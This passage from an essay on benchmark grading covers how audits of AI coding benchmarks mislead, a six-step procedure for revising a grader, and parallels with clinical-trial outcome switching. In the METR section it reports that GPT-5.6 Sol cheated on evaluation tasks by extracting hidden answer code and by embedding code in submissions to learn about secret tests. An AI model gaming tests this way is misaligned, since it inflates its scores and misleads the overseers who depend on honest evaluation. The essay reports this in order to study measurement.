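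OpenAI's estimate that about 30% of the tasks are broken still depends on the filter. The true share is higher if the filter missed faulty tasks among the other 445, and lower if reviewers tend to find fault with whatever they receive. Adding 50 unflagged tasks to the review, without telling the reviewers which ones they were, would have helped measure both errors.

The estimate also isn't an upper limit on scores. The best model in OpenAI's account passes 587 tasks (80.3%). By the engineers' count, only 482 tasks are sound, so the model must have passed at least 105 broken ones. It may have guessed or remembered an unstated requirement, or benefited from a lenient test. The audit doesn't show how many of those passes are deserved.

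The forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* describes an extreme example. The program flipt had an operator meant to check that a value is not in a list, but its original code did the opposite, and the benchmark's tests came from that version. One test therefore requires the answer "false" for the number 3 and a list that doesn't contain 3, so only a wrong solution can pass. Deleting the task would be fair to every system, but accepting one favoured model's failed answers would not.

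Reviewing randomly chosen tasks avoids some of these problems. Datacurve, which had built the rival benchmark DeepSWE, reviewed attempts at 30 randomly chosen SWE-Bench Pro tasks. VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard* reports that the grader was wrong on roughly a third of those attempts, wrongly accepting 8.5% and wrongly rejecting 24%. If both figures are shares of all the attempts, correcting every mistake would raise the average score by 15.5 points, while correcting only the wrongful rejections would raise it by 24. Thirty tasks is a small sample, and Datacurve had an interest in finding faults in a competing benchmark.

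### Audits that begin with the passes

Datacurve's own benchmark, DeepSWE, seems to have the opposite weakness. *Veritas* (2026), a study of how to build graders for agent tasks, tested 106 DeepSWE tasks by removing one block of changed lines from each official solution. The incomplete solution still received full marks on 36 tasks (34%). A missing block may sometimes be harmless, so this figure probably overestimates the share of graders that are too lenient. An audit of failures would hardly ever have found these cases, because the incomplete solutions passed.

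In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), four maintainers of three projects in SWE-bench Verified reviewed 296 fixes by AI models and decided whether they would accept them. METR sent them only fixes that had passed the tests, and counted every fix that had failed as rejected. The review could therefore lower the score but not raise it, the opposite of reviewing only failures.

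METR stated the assumption and checked it. The maintainers also reviewed 31 fixes that had failed the tests, covering 27 tasks, and found that the tests had rejected a valid fix on one task. Because the sample is small, the true share of such tasks could be anywhere from about 1% to 18% (95% Wilson interval). Correcting for the observed share gave similar results.

As a second check, METR had the maintainers review 47 human fixes that the projects had accepted years before, and they accepted only 68%. Without that control, a reader might have taken every rejection of an AI fix as evidence of bad work. After METR divided its scores by this human baseline, the maintainers' acceptance rate for AI fixes was still about 24 points below the test score on average.

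Part of that gap comes from the maintainers' stricter criterion, not from wrongful passes. They could reject a working fix because its style didn't suit the project. A team that adopted their standard would be changing what it measures, and should say so.

### A procedure for changing a grader

The refund team can correct the store-credit case that wrongly failed version B, and any later grading faults, in six steps.

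1. Somebody states the reason for the change without mentioning any system's score.
2. Reviewers examine a random sample of the grader's passes and a random sample of its failures, from every system compared.
3. The reviewers don't know which system produced an output or what verdict the grader gave.
4. The team regrades the stored outputs of all the systems under the corrected rule.
5. It publishes the old and new scores together, under a new version number.
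6. It labels the change as looser, stricter or both, and counts the verdicts that moved each way.

For step 1, "the returns policy allows store credit when a customer asks for it, and this criterion rejects it" is a sufficient reason, but "version B lost a case it deserved to win" is not. Somebody may have noticed the fault because version B failed, which is fine as long as the reason would be just as good if version A had offered store credit.

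A reason for correcting a grader is harder to tailor to a preferred result when it requires a reproducible demonstration. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) describes an audit of 2,265 programming tasks in which two AI models judged each test without seeing how often other models passed the task. Suspicion alone was not enough to record an error. To show that a test was too strict, the two models had to write a different fix, run it and have the test reject it. To show that a test was too lenient, they needed a counterexample that exposed a faulty fix. Whether the alternative fix was reasonable was still a matter of judgement, but that judgement concerned a specific piece of code. The refund team could likewise write a reply that meets the policy and show that the grader fails it.

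Step 2 is manageable on 60 cases, because the reviewers can read every reply. On a larger set they can estimate the corrected score from samples. If q is the original pass rate, u the share of sampled passes that were undeserved and v the share of sampled failures that were correct, the estimate is

q(1 − u) + (1 − q)v

In the earlier example of 1,000 outputs, q is 60%, u is 60/600 or 10%, and v is 60/400 or 15%, which gives the true pass rate of 60%. Reading 50 passes and 50 failures would add a standard error of about 3 points, so a team comparing two close systems would need to read more.

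Reviewers make mistakes too, and a control can show how many. *Veritas* tested its AI auditor on one grader written to be correct and another with a planted fault. To check human reviewers, the refund team could include a few replies it knows to be good or bad among those they review.

METR's maintainers didn't know whether a fix came from a person or a model, but METR told them that the fixes had passed automated tests. They needed to know this because they couldn't run the tests themselves, though it may have made them more trusting. The refund team can also hide the verdict. It should remove signs that identify a version, such as the summary B usually ends with, if this doesn't change what the reviewers are judging. Often the team can't do this, and it should then record that the reviewers could probably tell the versions apart.

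Hasanbeig and colleagues also regrade saved attempts, as in step 4, but warn that a rising pass rate is not evidence of better grading. On the tasks where they had revised criteria after comparing several model families, the share of wrong GPT-6 Astra outputs that passed rose from 11% to 61%. Part of the rise came from correcting mistaken official answers, and part came from revisions that made the grading worse.

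If a correction changes the task, stored outputs are no use and every system has to run again. In *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?*, the SWE-Gym researchers repaired unclear tasks by adding the missing requirement to the instructions. Such repairs can also reveal too much of the solution, so two models checked each one for hints, and the task then had to pass the whole audit again. Only 184 of 588 attempted repairs succeeded.

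For steps 5 and 6, a change log should give numbers. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* states for some changes whether they should affect existing scores. An entry from March 2026, for example, describes new safeguards for some OpenAI models' tools and says that no effect is expected. Regrading would turn the expectation into a measurement. The refund team's entry could read:

> Grader 1.1 now accepts store credit in one case if the customer asked for it, as the returns policy allows. This makes the grading looser, since one failure became a pass and no pass became a failure. Version A stays at 39 of 60, and version B goes from 45 to 46.

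The full procedure is too slow to use for every small correction. For this one, the team needs to regrade only two stored replies, one from each version. But if people report faults only when B fails, ten small, correct changes will together have the same effect as one large audit of B's failures. The team can collect proposed corrections, make them together when it issues the next version, and read a sample of passes at the same time.

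### METR's three figures for GPT-5.6 Sol

Sometimes people can't agree on a correct rule, and the score depends heavily on which one is chosen. METR (2026) met this problem in June when it measured the 50% time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. On METR's usual test software, the model's detected cheating rate was higher than that of any public model METR had evaluated. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a fault in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others its trial submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests.

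| How to treat an attempt with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as a failure (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave it out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as a success | over 270 hours | none given |

Counting cheating as failure measures how often the model completes a task within the rules, and may understate what it could have done honestly. Counting it as success measures how often the model satisfies the grader by any means. Leaving out the attempts that involved cheating is not neutral, because cheating was not spread evenly over the tasks. Excluding them removed all the data on several long tasks, which provide most of the information about a strong model's horizon.

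The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. If METR had published only one figure, readers could not have known how much it depended on the rule. METR does not treat any of the three as a robust measurement. It judged that the model was not far ahead of its rivals by relying on other benchmark results and the long-term trend.

Because METR already had a standard rule, it could identify one figure as the continuation of its earlier practice instead of choosing a rule after seeing which number looked best. A fixed rule doesn't make the comparison with earlier models fully fair, however. Marking cheating as failure corrects only the wrongful passes that METR detects, so a model that hides its cheating better, or that METR examines less closely, will receive a higher score. METR also notes that the wording of the tasks and prompts can influence how often a model cheats.

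The refund team could use the same kind of report if its experts disagree about store credit that the customer didn't ask for. The team would keep the current rule for the main score, regrade both versions under the alternative, and show the two results side by side. If B leads under both rules, the team can compare the versions without settling the dispute.

### Outcome switching in clinical trials

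Researchers running a clinical trial normally register in advance which outcomes they will measure, such as deaths within a year. If they choose the main outcome after seeing the results, they can pick one that favours the treatment. This practice, called outcome switching, has the same effect as choosing a grading rule once the scores are known.

The COMPare project (Goldacre et al., 2019) compared 67 trials published in five leading medical journals with their registered plans or protocols to see how often the reported outcomes differed from the planned ones. On average, the trials correctly reported 76% of their planned main outcomes and 55% of their planned secondary ones, and added 5.4 new outcomes without declaring them. The project sent the journals letters about 58 of the trials, and the journals published 23 of those letters.

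All five journals had endorsed reporting standards that allow researchers to change an outcome if they disclose and explain the change. Editors who supported this rule still published papers with undisclosed changes, which left readers unable to tell a sensible change from a convenient one. An automatic comparison of the grader's old and new versions, required before a score goes into any report, would be harder to overlook than a general promise to disclose.

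Some researchers and editors objected that COMPare had misjudged particular trials, partly because a registry entry can be less complete than the full protocol. Both sides could then point to a document written in advance. A team avoids this kind of dispute by naming one file as the authoritative version of its grading rules.

Lowering the mark that a system must reach before release is a different kind of loosening, because every score stays the same and only the decision changes. If the refund team had required 80% and lowered this to 75% after version B scored 75%, regrading would not reveal the problem. Companies' policies on dangerous AI can change in a similar way. In February 2026, Anthropic published version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, which dropped an earlier pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. As Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety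 restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026), the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. This changed what Anthropic promised to do, not how it graded a test. Because the change was public, readers could compare the two versions and criticise the new one, but publication doesn't make a weaker commitment as protective as the old one. When a developer changes a release threshold, it should report the decision that the old threshold would have produced for the same system, as it would report an old score beside a new one.
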